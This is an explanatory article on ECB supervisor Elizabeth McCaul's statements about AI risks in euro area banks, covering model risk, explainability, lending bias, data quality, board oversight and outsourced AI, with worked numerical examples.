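# Elizabeth McCaul on the risks of AI in banks: models, explainability and governance

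## Elizabeth McCaul's role at the ECB and her public record on AI

Elizabeth McCaul is an American banking supervisor who sat on the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB) from 2019 to 2024. The board directs the supervision of the euro area's largest banks. During her term, those banks increasingly used artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate whether borrowers would repay, flag suspicious payments and answer customers' questions. McCaul discussed the risks several times, usually briefly, in speeches or articles on wider subjects. She addressed models that give wrong results, systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, discrimination against customers, unreliable data, and directors who know too little about technology to question it.

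### From New York to Frankfurt

McCaul came to AI from bank supervision, with no background in computing. Central Banking's speaker biography, *Elizabeth McCaul*, begins with her ten years as an investment banker at Goldman Sachs. In 1995 she joined the New York State Banking Department, and from 1997 to 2003 she ran it as Superintendent of Banks. She then moved to Promontory Financial Group, a consultancy, where she founded the New York office and later led the European business. Some of her work there was for public authorities. In *Interview with American Banker*, McCaul (2022) recalled that the ECB hired her to help design its supervisory organisation before it existed. She later joined that organisation.

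Elizabeth McCaul almost certainly took her seat on the ECB's Supervisory Board in December 2019, although published accounts disagree. The ECB announced her appointment, for a single five-year term, on 11 July 2019 in *New members of the Supervisory Board appointed* (2019). *Elizabeth McCaul on supervision, new macrodynamics and investing in suptech*, an interview published after she left, says she took her seat that month, but the curriculum vitae in Capital Link's *Elizabeth McCaul* gives December. The end of her term supports the December date. In June 2024 the ECB (2024) named successors to three members whose terms would end between August and November, and a five-year term ending in late November 2024 must have begun around 1 December 2019. McCaul was still in office on 26 November 2024, when she told a meeting of bankers that her mandate was coming to an end (McCaul, 2024, *Objects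 in the rearview mirror are closer than they appear*).

On the board, McCaul chaired the steering committee on the digital agenda. In the American Banker interview, she divided that agenda into three parts: banks' IT resilience, including cloud computing and cyber risk; financial technology firms and other new entrants; and "suptech", supervisors' own technology. Banks' use of AI was not a separate part, which may help explain why she said much more in public about the ECB's AI tools than about banks' AI tools.

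### What the ECB supervises, and what it does not

ECB Banking Supervision directly supervises the largest euro area banks, of which there were 114 when McCaul was appointed, according to Reuters' *ECB hires ex-Goldman Sachs banker as watchdog* (2019). It works with national authorities in the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), a joint system that dates from 2014 and grew out of the financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. The Supervisory Board plans and carries out the ECB's supervisory tasks and drafts its decisions on banks. In 2019 it had a chair, a vice-chair, representatives of 19 national authorities and four members appointed by the ECB. McCaul was one of those four, so her speeches carry the weight of a senior official but do not bind the other two dozen members.

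The board's main instrument is the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), a yearly assessment of each bank. According to the consultancy Reply, supervisors assess the bank's business model, governance and risk management, capital, and liquidity, which is its ability to meet payments as they fall due. They give scores from 1 (best) to 4. The resulting decision sets the bank's minimum capital and liquid assets and lists the weaknesses it must fix by a deadline. If the bank misses the deadline, supervisors can restrict its business, demand changes in its management or impose fines. McCaul (2023), in *Rising to the challenge*, preferred to address poor governance first through clear instructions with deadlines, and to use extra capital only later. AI is not a separate category in the assessment, so a bank that used it badly, for instance by leaving a model unchecked, would presumably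 score worse on governance and risk management.

The 2013 regulation behind the SSM gave the ECB prudential tasks, which concern whether a bank is safe and sound, and left national authorities to supervise compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. McCaul's longest passage on AI in banks nevertheless comes from a conference about using AI against financial crime, which the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo organised in Turin. There, in *Technology is neither good nor bad, but humans make it so*, McCaul (2022) explained that compliance failures matter to a prudential supervisor because they can ruin a bank's reputation or even threaten its survival, and often point to deeper faults in its governance and controls. The ECB therefore has to take account of what the anti-money-laundering supervisors find.

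### Her statements on AI, in order

- Turin, 13 July 2022. McCaul set out a general argument about technology and the people who make it, and named opacity, bias, model risk, data governance and outsourcing as matters that banks using AI have to control.
- Rome, 10 March 2023. At a conference of Consob, Italy's securities regulator, McCaul (2023), in *Supervising the future of banking*, gave survey figures on how many banks used AI and warned that many might be underestimating the pace of change.
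- Florence, 17 April 2023. Five weeks after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in the United States, McCaul asked an audience of non-executive directors how their boards were weighing up ChatGPT and its risks.
- *Revue Banque*, 26 February 2024. For this French trade magazine McCaul (2024), in *From data to decisions*, listed the risks that banks run with AI, among them unreliable training data and unclear accountability, and added that people did not yet fully understand the risks of AI.
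- The ECB's Supervision Blog, 11 July 2024. McCaul (2024), in *A key step in assessing SSM banks’ digitalisation journey and related risks*, announced that supervisors would start to review specific technologies more broadly, including the uses to which banks put AI.
- Frankfurt, 18 September 2024. McCaul (2024), in *The future of European banking supervision*, observed that AI was playing a growing part in banks' daily business while banks came to depend more and more on data, IT platforms and outside suppliers.
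- Frankfurt, 26 November 2024. In her last weeks in office McCaul argued that supervisors who build and use AI themselves learn its risks, and so recognise them more easily in banks.

None of these is wholly about the risks of AI in banks. The Turin speech comes closest, but much of it is about the design of a new European anti-money-laundering authority. The *Revue Banque* article spends little more than a paragraph on the risks to banks, and most of the rest describes software for supervisors. The September 2024 speech has the same emphasis, as does a 2023 speech reported in Finadium's *ECB’s McCaul announces “suptech cockpit” for real-time bank supervision using AI*. In *AI Principles*, the outside commentator ecbwatch calls her the "robo-supervisor" and complains that the ECB had issued no detailed policy on AI more broadly until Pedro Machado set out some principles. Machado joined the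 board as McCaul and two colleagues left it.

McCaul's record is also limited because her fullest treatment of AI in banks, in Turin, came four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It belongs to the period of credit-scoring models and transaction monitoring. She later discussed generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, only a few sentences at a time. In her November 2024 speech, she sorted the risks facing banks by their place in the field of vision and put generative AI in the peripheral vision. She gave far more attention to the growth of lenders outside the banking system and the danger of state-backed cyberattacks.

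Since leaving the ECB, she has spoken mainly about supervision. Central Banking's *Elizabeth McCaul on supervision, new macro-dynamics and investing in suptech* opens with the pandemic and the other shocks of her term, and she contributed to Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a study of supervisory culture. Central Banking also listed her as chair of sessions on risk and resilience at its London meetings on 10 and 11 June 2026, and as a panellist on data innovation in central banks. The usable record of her views on AI risk in banks runs from July 2022 to November 2024.

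### The argument from Turin

The title of the Turin speech adapts a law of the historian Melvin Kranzberg, who wrote in 1986 that technology is neither good nor bad, "nor is it neutral". McCaul kept the first half and replaced the second with "but humans make it so", a phrase adapted from *Hamlet*. On its own, her version sounds like the familiar claim that only the users of a tool are to blame for the harm it does. Two of her examples fit that reading. A hammer can build a home or hurt somebody, and chlorine can be used for sanitation or chemical warfare.

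She also said that technology is not neutral, the part of Kranzberg's law that her title omits, because people design and program it and their societies are not neutral. Her example was bias in AI, which can lead to discrimination if nobody looks for it and corrects it.

These two ideas put the fault in different places. A hammer does harm only when somebody uses it, so it makes sense to watch the user, but a biased lending model is flawed before anyone at the bank switches it on, so somebody has to examine how it was made. McCaul did not separate the two ideas, but her advice covers both, since she asked banks to attend to the programming of AI as well as to its governance and testing. A machine-learning system picks up patterns from past records, and it can treat groups of people unequally even if none of its programmers were prejudiced. McCaul's remark that technology reflects the biases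 of the surrounding society is consistent with this, but she did not explain how bias enters a system.

She concluded that any technological solution needs a suitable regulatory framework, enough supervisory oversight, and users, including supervisors, who understand its limits and risks as deeply as its potential. She wanted clear rules and welcomed the European Commission's plan for a law on AI, which was still a draft at the time.

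Understanding is the most demanding of the three, because a bank's staff rely on a model's output every day, while laws and supervisors act on the bank from outside and at intervals. It is also the hardest to achieve with the "black box" systems that worried her most, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. She came closest to saying how anyone acquires such understanding in November 2024, when she spoke about supervisors learning from their own AI. The idea is plausible up to a point, but many of the ECB tools she described search, translate or summarise documents, and using them will teach a supervisor only a limited amount about a model that decides who gets a mortgage.

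### Supervisors who do not choose, and banks that may be too slow

McCaul called for oversight, but she wrote in *Revue Banque* that the ECB's role is to keep banks safe and sound, not to dictate their business models or the technologies they use. This was also the ECB's position. A year earlier, its *Banks’ digital transformation* (2023) had promised a neutral approach to both business models and technology, and Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, still described supervision as "technology-neutral". "Neutral" here describes the supervisor's attitude, so the policy is compatible with Kranzberg's law. Machado's title is harder to reconcile with that law, because it calls the technology itself neutral, which McCaul had denied.

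McCaul left the choice to the banks, but she cared what they chose. In Rome she recalled a saying of Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, the Italian economist and central banker, that supervisors have no business protecting dinosaur banks from extinction. She thought the comparison with dinosaurs was no longer fair, but she feared that many banks were underestimating both the speed of innovation and the urgency of their own transformation, and she pointed to the generative language model that had appeared in the preceding months. Her figures gave this fear some support. Nearly all the large banks in the ECB's survey had a digital strategy, but some strategies were incomplete, and the average budget for carrying them out was only 4% of operating costs in 2021.

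A supervisor who tells banks to hurry is perhaps not perfectly neutral, but the July 2024 blog offers a way to reconcile urgency with neutrality. McCaul asked for a properly reasoned assessment of the risks from banks that limit their digitalisation as well as from those that press ahead, and noted that either decision can have good or bad consequences. On that view, the ECB wants to see a bank's reasons and leaves the choice of technology to the bank.

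Her figure for AI comes from the same survey. In the summer of 2022 the ECB questioned 105 large banks under its direct supervision, and 60% were using AI, with more uses in development. The ECB's *Take-aways from the horizontal assessment of the survey on digital transformation* (2023) lists chatbots, credit scoring and algorithmic trading as the most relevant uses, but adds that AI on average had a lower relevance for the banks' business. This is slightly at odds with McCaul's Turin speech that same summer, in which she described AI as already deeply ingrained in the financial system. The banks' answers were also self-assessments and varied a great deal, a caveat McCaul made herself. She said that supervisors would verify the results.

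By February 2026 the share had passed 85%, according to Machado, who cited the ECB's annual data collection on innovative technologies. An ECB newsletter from November 2025 had already shown a rise between 2023 and 2024, based on supervisory reports from 107 banks in the first year and 110 in the second. The share has clearly risen, but the size of the increase from 60% to 85% is less certain because the first figure comes from a one-off survey and the second from the annual data collection. Both figures also include banks that use AI in any form, so a bank with a single chatbot counts the same as one that runs every loan application through a model.

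## Model risk, explainability, bias and data quality in bank AI

More than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision now use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), but far fewer use AI to assess borrowers. In 2025 supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) says the ten using it for credit scoring were about 67% of all supervised banks with such systems in production, while the ten using it for fraud detection were about 26%. That implies that, of about 110 supervised banks, roughly 15 use AI for credit scoring and roughly 38 for fraud detection.

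These workshops offer a weak test of McCaul's concerns. Each bank met supervisors for three or four hours and described its own practice, and the ECB did not treat the answers as a supervisory assessment. In *AI's impact on banking*, the newsletter article on the workshops, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn against generalising from so small a sample. Banks talking to their supervisor have reason to present themselves well, so the weaknesses they admitted probably deserve more weight than the strengths they claimed.

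### Model risk

In Turin, McCaul called for "quality assurance or backtesting", which she thought especially relevant for machine learning. In 2024 she listed model management among the emerging risks. She did not describe how models go wrong, so the explanation here is the standard one.

A bank builds a credit-scoring model from records of past loans. They show what the bank knew when it lent, such as the borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower later defaulted. A training program searches for the combination of inputs that best separates the people who defaulted from those who repaid. The model then estimates a new applicant's probability of default, say 2%. The bank usually refuses applicants whose probability is above some cut-off and charges the riskier borrowers it accepts more.

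Errors can enter at each of these steps. The records cover only people the bank accepted, so they are a poor guide to applicants like those it rejected. A very flexible model may fit chance patterns in the old data that will not recur. The economy may change between training and use. A sound model can also do harm if a bank uses it on a group it was not built for, such as applying a model built on salaried employees to the self-employed.

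Quality assurance can catch some of this before launch, for example by testing the model on loans the developers kept out of the training data. Backtesting comes later and compares predictions with what borrowers did. It works on both simple scorecards and machine learning models, but it matters more for machine learning because a person can read a ten-line scorecard and notice that it rewards missed payments, while nobody can read several hundred decision trees that way.

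Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 2%. It expects 200 defaults and gets 320. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation of the count, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14. The excess of 120 is more than eight times that, so chance is not a credible explanation. If each loan was for €10,000 and the bank loses 60% of that on a default, it loses €1.92 million instead of the €1.2 million it allowed for when it priced the loans.

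However, borrowers do not default independently, because a recession causes many of them to default at once. If the true default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, or 50 loans in 10,000, the standard deviation of the count rises to √(14² + 50²), about 52. A count of 320 defaults is then a little over two standard deviations from the forecast, which is unusual but could happen in a bad year. The bank would have to find out whether other lenders' defaults also rose, and whether its own excess was concentrated in one product or region.

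Backtesting is also slow, because a prediction about the next twelve months takes twelve months to check, and the bank keeps lending in the meantime. It can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 2% default rate for each of 10,000 borrowers, but half of them default at a rate of 1% and half at 3%. The bank will see the 200 defaults it expected and may conclude that the model is accurate, even though it is overcharging the safer half and undercharging the riskier half.

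None of the workshop banks lets a model go on learning after deployment. Singh and colleagues give stability and auditability as the reasons. The policy also makes backtesting easier, since a model that changed every day would leave no fixed version to test. But a fixed model gradually loses accuracy as the data change, and Machado wants banks to monitor performance continuously so that they notice this "drift". The workshop banks did monitor their models, but few had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures for an AI failure. Some still ran their older scoring tools beside the new ones, at least for a time, which gave them a second score to compare.

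### Explainability

McCaul named transparency and explainability as two of the most important challenges for AI. She used the terms to mean that users can "understand and trust" what an AI system produces, and said, "We don't want a black box AI." She thought this mattered most where AI is used to make decisions, because the outcomes could be inaccurate or unfair.

McCaul's definition combines understanding and trust, but people can have one without the other. A loan officer may trust a model because it has usually been right, without understanding it, and someone who understands a model may find good reason to stop trusting it. Understanding seems more useful to a bank that has to control its models. Machado later left trust out, arguing that a bank cannot truly control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms that are meaningful for decisions.

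Some models are easy to interpret. A scorecard might add 30 points for five years in the same job and subtract 40 for a recent missed payment, and those points explain a refusal. Other models need separate software to explain their results. One common type adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, and no one could follow every step even if the bank printed them all out. The software varies the inputs, records how the score changes, and attributes a share of the result to each input. If the model puts an applicant's risk at 6% and the average is 2%, the software might attribute 2.5 of the extra four percentage points to her debts, 1 to her short time in the job and 0.5 to everything else.

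These figures are useful, but it is easy to read too much into them. They describe how the model behaves, so they do not show that paying off her debts would make the applicant 2.5 points safer. When two inputs rise and fall together, as income and rent do, the split of credit between them depends on the convention the software uses. Varying inputs one at a time can also produce unrealistic applicants, such as a tenant with a high rent and no income, for whom the model's output means very little. Another technique builds a simple copy of the complex model, which may match it well on average but badly for the one customer who has complained. There is a strong case for using a readable model where it predicts nearly as well, but it is hard to know how much accuracy a bank would give up. The workshop banks reported gains from AI but did not publish figures that would settle this.

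Tree-based models were the main type in the workshops for both credit scoring and fraud detection, while the banks used neural networks, which are even harder to follow, mainly for fraud. Most banks had explainability tools, and most told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could name the factors behind a result but could not explain the process in detail, and Singh and colleagues write that a few seemed to lack full transparency about how some models work. The banks also had no common understanding of what explainability means, which makes the majority's answer less reassuring because a system that one bank calls fully explainable might count as only partly explainable at another.

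None of the 13 banks used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons for not using it in credit scoring. Banks may have started using it for these purposes since, but the 85% figure for generative AI doesn't show that, because it covers any use, including document analysis and customer service.

In Turin, McCaul also applied the point to financial crime. She said a lack of transparency and explainability could undermine the use of AI against money laundering and expose the bank to operational and reputational risks. An example, again with invented numbers, suggests why. A bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its model catches 90% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

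| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, about 8%, are correct. The model classifies 99% of all transactions correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. Legitimate payments are so numerous that wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Halving that error rate would raise the share of correct alerts only to about 15%.

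For every real case, staff have to rule out about eleven false ones, and with only a risk score they don't know what to investigate first. They can check a specific reason, such as nine cash deposits just under a reporting limit followed by a transfer abroad. The workshop banks said AI had reduced their false positives and fraud losses, but Singh and colleagues note that banks still find it hard to put a financial figure on its benefits.

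The workshops also covered fraud but not money laundering, which is probably the harder problem. Fraud victims usually complain, so the bank learns what its model missed, but nobody complains about laundered money. The 100 missed transactions in the table would stay hidden, and a real bank could not be sure that its model caught 90%. Backtesting is therefore weaker for money laundering than for lending, so the reasons behind each alert matter more.

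Someone must also have the authority to act on an explanation. Fraud alerts at the workshop banks went to expert investigators. In lending, AI mostly supported a human decision; the main exception was small retail loans. But some banks took "human in the loop" to mean only an employee who explains the decision afterwards if the customer asks, and does not check it.

### Bias

McCaul said that algorithms can reduce discrimination in consumer lending, citing *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), a study of American mortgages. She said there were also reports of AI perpetuating racial, gender and other forms of discrimination, but cited no source for them.

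Lending discrimination is hard to measure because a lender may charge two people different rates when one is riskier. Bartlett and colleagues therefore studied loans on which someone other than the lender carries most of the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), guarantee many American mortgages, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. If two borrowers pose the same risk under such a scheme but pay different rates, creditworthiness is unlikely to explain the difference. The study found that Latinx and Black borrowers paid significantly more than white borrowers of equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with a large minority population, at a cost of over $450 million a year.

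They then compared fintech lenders with other lenders. The racial gap was about the same for GSE mortgages, but it was smaller at fintech lenders for FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019. The same team's 2019 working paper, discussed in the NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, had found that algorithms discriminated about 40% less, a simpler and more hopeful result.

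The published study therefore supports McCaul's claim that this can happen, but only for part of the market. It compares types of lender and does not examine any particular algorithm. Because American borrowers can pay an upfront fee for a lower rate, a gap in interest rates may overstate the gap in total mortgage cost.

An algorithm that is not given a borrower's race can still produce unequal results, because a permitted variable such as postcode can act as a proxy for race. Where ethnic groups live in different districts, a model that gives lower scores to certain postcodes will give lower scores to certain groups. Part-time work or a career break can be a proxy for sex in the same way. Removing a proxy often achieves little, because the remaining variables together carry much of the same information. Some proxies also predict default for good reasons, so a bank cannot remove everything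 that correlates with a protected trait and keep a working model.

A newer study, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), shares an author with the one McCaul cited. It audited 79,251 personal loans that an American fintech platform made in 2019 without human intervention, and compared the profits from different groups of borrowers. If a lender prices risk correctly, its loans to different groups should earn about the same, and an unusually high return suggests that a group has paid too much. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Men and Black borrowers had higher default rates, and the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so loans to these groups should have been more profitable.

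The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers rebuilt a model from the same inputs, without race or gender. It overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but American law forbids using them. The change would also have raised approval rates for women by 1.5 percentage points and cut them for Black borrowers by 3. Two definitions of fairness, ignoring a trait and charging equal prices for equal risk, conflicted in this case, and better programming alone would not have reconciled them.

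The backtesting McCaul calls for has to compare a model's predictions with outcomes group by group, because overall performance can hide errors about particular groups. A common measure of a credit model is how often it ranks a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. The model without race and gender did so 66.5% of the time and the model with them 66.7%, so overall performance barely differed even though the first model misjudged two groups and the second did not. To compare results by group, a bank needs to know who belongs to which group. The platform could not legally ask, so it inferred race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names, which adds error to the results. The audit covers only one lender and tests the prices of loans, not refusals.

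Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in American mortgage denials. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from their data account for at least part of it. Language models did worse in a Lehigh University experiment described in *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024). Commercial models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical files. Because only race differed, this is the clearest evidence of unequal treatment among these studies, but none of the banks at the ECB's workshops used language models to score borrowers.

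All of these studies are American, so they don't show how large the problem is at euro area banks. They do suggest that McCaul was right not to give a general verdict, since the direction of the bias varied with the lender, the product and the group. Machado has since given prudential supervisors a reason to care about bias, which is that it can threaten the bank itself if it leads the bank to systematically underestimate or misprice risk. The fintech platform's lower returns on two groups of borrowers are a mild example.

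### Data quality

In her *Revue Banque* article, McCaul raised concerns about the confidentiality and reliability of training data but did not elaborate on either. Confidentiality is at risk because banks train models on customers' financial data, sometimes on an outside supplier's computers, and because a generative model can occasionally reproduce passages from its training data.

The harm from unreliable data is harder to notice. Suppose a bank merges the loan records of two subsidiaries, one of which recorded income before tax and the other after tax. A model trained on the merged file will treat €3,000 a month as the same income in both sets of records, so it will tend to underestimate the risk of borrowers whose income was recorded before tax. A review of the code would not find the problem, because the code is correct.

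On risk data more generally, McCaul said in her Florence speech of April 2023 that risk data aggregation and reporting was the worst-rated part of internal governance in the 2022 SREP. Risk data aggregation and reporting is a bank's ability to collect accurate and complete risk figures from all its units in time to use them. She said adequate capabilities were "still the exception" seven years after the ECB had reviewed the matter, and that the number of outstanding supervisory measures was growing. She partly blamed fragmented IT systems and held boards accountable for data quality.

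That finding was not about AI, and it does not prove that banks train their models on bad data. A bank may have excellent historical data on its own mortgages and still need weeks to add up its exposure to one large company across twenty countries. But models and risk reports often use data from the same systems, so a bank that cannot reconcile its records for a board report may well struggle to reconcile them for a training set.

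The workshops give this inference some support. Several banks were considering extending their data governance rules to AI, but only a few reported applying data management standards effectively in practice and adapting them to what AI models need. Singh and colleagues call this critical because poor inputs inevitably lead to unreliable results, and they themselves link it to risk data aggregation. The better practices included keeping one authoritative "golden" source for each piece of data and requiring approval for any exception. The banks' answers were weaker on data quality than on McCaul's other three concerns. The older problem of poor risk data also persists. *Resilience Redefined*, a summary of the ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028 by the consultancy Grant Thornton, describes a new system-wide strategy to address it after repeated complaints of slow progress.

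## What she expected of bank boards and managers

McCaul held boards responsible for weaknesses like these. She described their duties most fully in an April 2023 speech in Florence to non-executive directors, who oversee a bank without running it. Only a few sentences of the speech concern AI, but the duties she described apply to lending models as well as to the rest of a bank's business.

### A board that can challenge

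McCaul pointed out that Silicon Valley Bank, which had just collapsed, had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. She wanted non-executives to question managers and resist groupthink, a particular danger when a few people dominate an isolated board. She also called non-executives supervisors' "eyes and ears at the table", which is slightly awkward because directors owe their duties to the bank.

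She accepted that board structures differ from country to country, but called independence, collective knowledge and enough time "non-negotiable". Time meant both each director's own time and time for debate in meetings. A board that lacks independence may approve a lending tool because the chief executive wants it, and a board that lacks time may approve it in ten minutes at the end of a long agenda. "Collective" knowledge means that the board as a whole must understand the bank's risks, so not every director needs to know how a model works. That is realistic, but if only one director understands models, the others will probably defer to that person and fall back into groupthink.

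Her evidence that boards fell short came from the ECB's assessments. In the 2022 SREP, 73% of banks scored 3 for internal governance, on a scale where 4 is the worst, and none scored 1. Almost half were under at least one supervisory measure concerning the management body (the EU law term for a board, including both executives and non-executives). At about a third of banks, formally independent non-executives made up less than half of the board. These figures measure governance in general, not how well any bank handled AI. They are also several years old, but according to the consultancy iason (2026), supervisors still saw structural weaknesses in the effectiveness of management bodies in 2025.

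The figure most relevant to AI is that 14% of supervised banks reported that their board members had no knowledge of IT risk. The banks had little reason to exaggerate their boards' ignorance. Directors who understand outages and cyberattacks may also know nothing about statistical models, so presumably well under 86% of the boards could have questioned a machine-learning system.

She then turned to ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million active users two months after its launch. She asked the directors how boards were evaluating its effect on ways of working or on the material that goes into strategy, and how they would assess the risks of using such tools. She did not answer these questions, and concluded only that boards need different skills for risks of this kind.

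The question about strategy was a good one, and the lack of answers is understandable because ChatGPT was less than five months old. If a manager drafts a strategy paper with a chatbot that generates a false figure for the bank's market share, the directors may approve a plan based on that figure. The bank may never apply its usual model controls, because nobody thought of the chatbot as a model.

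She was more definite about data. She held boards accountable for its quality and wanted them to set aside enough money to improve the bank's risk data for as long as the work takes. Such projects can last for years, and a new management team looking for savings will be tempted to cut one that has no visible benefit yet.

### One credit tool, from proposal to review

EU law makes the management body ultimately responsible for the bank, but several groups share the work. Executives make decisions, and non-executives challenge them. The control functions (risk management, compliance and internal audit) carry out independent checks, and supervisors follow up.

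McCaul's blog post of July 2024 introduced an ECB report, *Digitalisation*, that adds detail to this outline with 14 criteria and many examples of sound practice. The ECB drew on targeted reviews of 21 banks, ten on-site inspections and its 2022 survey. The criteria cover digitalisation as a whole, and McCaul named AI as a subject for later reviews, but they still fit an AI tool fairly well.

Suppose a bank wants to buy a machine-learning tool that scores applications for personal loans of up to €20,000. One executive has to be responsible for the project and set out what the tool is for and how the bank will judge whether it works. The targets might be decisions in ten minutes instead of two days, with defaults no higher than 2%. McCaul reported that many banks had not set sufficiently detailed targets, including for the effect on profit and loss, and so could not tell whether their digital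 strategies were working.

Risk management and compliance take part before the bank decides. The ECB wants these control functions to have a strong role in approving new products, and it found that some had a veto over digital strategy. In this example, model validation specialists run the tool on the bank's own past loans and find that it ranks salaried borrowers accurately but self-employed ones poorly. They also trace the income data back to its source, check that a named person is responsible for its quality, and advise leaving the self-employed out.

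The executive would rather launch to everyone, because the self-employed make up a fifth of the market. The ECB expects control functions to have direct access to the non-executives, so the non-executives can hear the advice from the validators and not only from the executive in charge of the project. They can ask what the extra lending is worth, how many bad loans would wipe out the gain, and who has the authority to switch the tool off.

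The ECB observed that most banks had a digital committee at non-executive level. But McCaul wrote that non-executives at many of the banks under review had a lot of room to improve how they discussed and oversaw digital strategy.

After the launch, the bank needs limits beyond which it must make a decision. The ECB describes thresholds that act as "red flags", and this bank might suspend the tool for any product whose default rate exceeds 3%. The ECB also asks whether banks re-examine their scoring models when customers' behaviour changes, for example when a new app attracts people who would never have visited a branch.

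Complaints can reveal problems that don't show up in default figures. The ECB considers it sound practice for a bank's complaints team to study patterns in past complaints and predict which digital changes will cause trouble. This could be especially useful for a credit tool, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but some of them will complain.

All of this depends on the validators being able to examine the tool properly. If they cannot, the executive, the non-executives and eventually the supervisors rely on the company that sold it.

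### AI from outside suppliers

In Turin, McCaul mentioned outsourced AI in only one sentence, saying that it might bring "further challenges". She said much more about suppliers in her speech *Supervisory expectations on cloud outsourcing* (McCaul, 2024). Essentially all the large banks under ECB supervision, she said, used cloud services, which are computing power and software rented over the internet. Cloud contracts made up about 15% of all outsourcing contracts, and half of the cloud contracts covered critical or important functions.

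The speech's main points also apply to AI, though AI was not its subject. A bank keeps full responsibility for a service it buys. It should not rely solely on suppliers' certificates, and McCaul compared too much trust in these certificates with the financial sector's trust in credit rating agencies before 2008. She also warned about lock-in, where a bank cannot leave a supplier without great cost or disruption, and wanted banks to have exit plans and test their recovery from an abrupt loss of service.

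The supplier of the credit tool might treat the model's workings as a trade secret and offer a certificate of accuracy based on borrowers in another country. It might also update the model with little notice, leaving the bank with a version its validators haven't tested. If the bank has let its loan assessors go, it would struggle to carry out an exit plan that relies on returning to manual assessment.

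The ECB's criteria cover any critical dependency on software or another company, even if the contract doesn't legally count as outsourcing. They include connections between suppliers, internal audit's access to the agreements, and ownership of the technology. This breadth suits AI because a bank may buy a product from a small firm that runs another company's model on a third company's computers, and a list of the bank's direct contracts would show only the small firm.

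Even a careful board can protect only its own bank. The ECB noted in October 2025 that many banks outsource some critical functions to a few providers, which could expose them to common risks. If several banks used the same credit tool and it misjudged self-employed borrowers, the error would appear at all of them, and each board might compare its results with competitors' and conclude that they were normal.

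The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on financial firms' IT risks that has applied since January 2025, covers some of this. It requires banks to assess concentration risk when they depend on critical technology suppliers, and banks remain ultimately responsible for complying with financial law.

In Florence, McCaul welcomed DORA for a different reason: it would make training for boards a requirement of EU law. That responds directly to the 14% of banks whose directors knew nothing about IT risk. It may do less for AI, because training in IT resilience is mainly about systems that fail or come under attack, whereas a credit tool can run for years without interruption while misjudging a fifth of its applicants.

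### Enforcement

In Florence, McCaul put setting deadlines before requiring extra capital. If the bank launched its tool for self-employed borrowers against the validators' advice, supervisors might give it six months to retest the tool and explain the decision. If the board did not take this seriously enough, supervisors could restrict the tool to salaried borrowers, demand changes in management or fine the bank.

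McCaul gave somewhat less emphasis to capital add-ons, which require a bank to fund more of its business with its owners' money. She described them as among a supervisor's "sharpest swords" but not always the best way to change how a bank runs itself. An add-on of half a percentage point on €20 billion of risk-weighted assets means €100 million of extra capital. That money would absorb losses on bad loans, and the cost might get the board's attention, but the tool would still produce wrong assessments of people. She still said supervisors can and should use add-ons as well to achieve the desired results.

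This approach can be slow. In the same speech, McCaul complained that banks still had poor risk data seven years after an ECB review, which suggests that deadlines had not been enough. By November 2024 the ECB was reforming the SREP, partly to make such measures enforceable and legally binding, and McCaul promised sanctions, if necessary, for severe or persistent problems. She also wanted supervisors to be predictable, telling banks in advance what they expected and what would follow if banks did not deliver it.

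### The guide that did not appear

A guide on governance and risk culture was supposed to provide some of that predictability. The ECB (2024) consulted on a draft until 16 October 2024, and McCaul told bankers the following month that the final version was due in early 2025. It never came out, and in June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would replace the draft with a report only on good practices, planned for the first quarter of 2027. Before that, the European Banking Authority, which writes detailed guidelines for banks across the EU, is due to finish revising its own guidelines on internal governance.

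Frank Elderson (2026), vice-chair of the Supervisory Board, attributed the change to that revision and to feedback in over 1,000 comments in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*. He stressed that ECB guides are not binding and that, when a bank departs from one, supervisors should discuss the underlying risk with it rather than react to the departure itself. A bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of the good practices, if its own arrangements suit it better.

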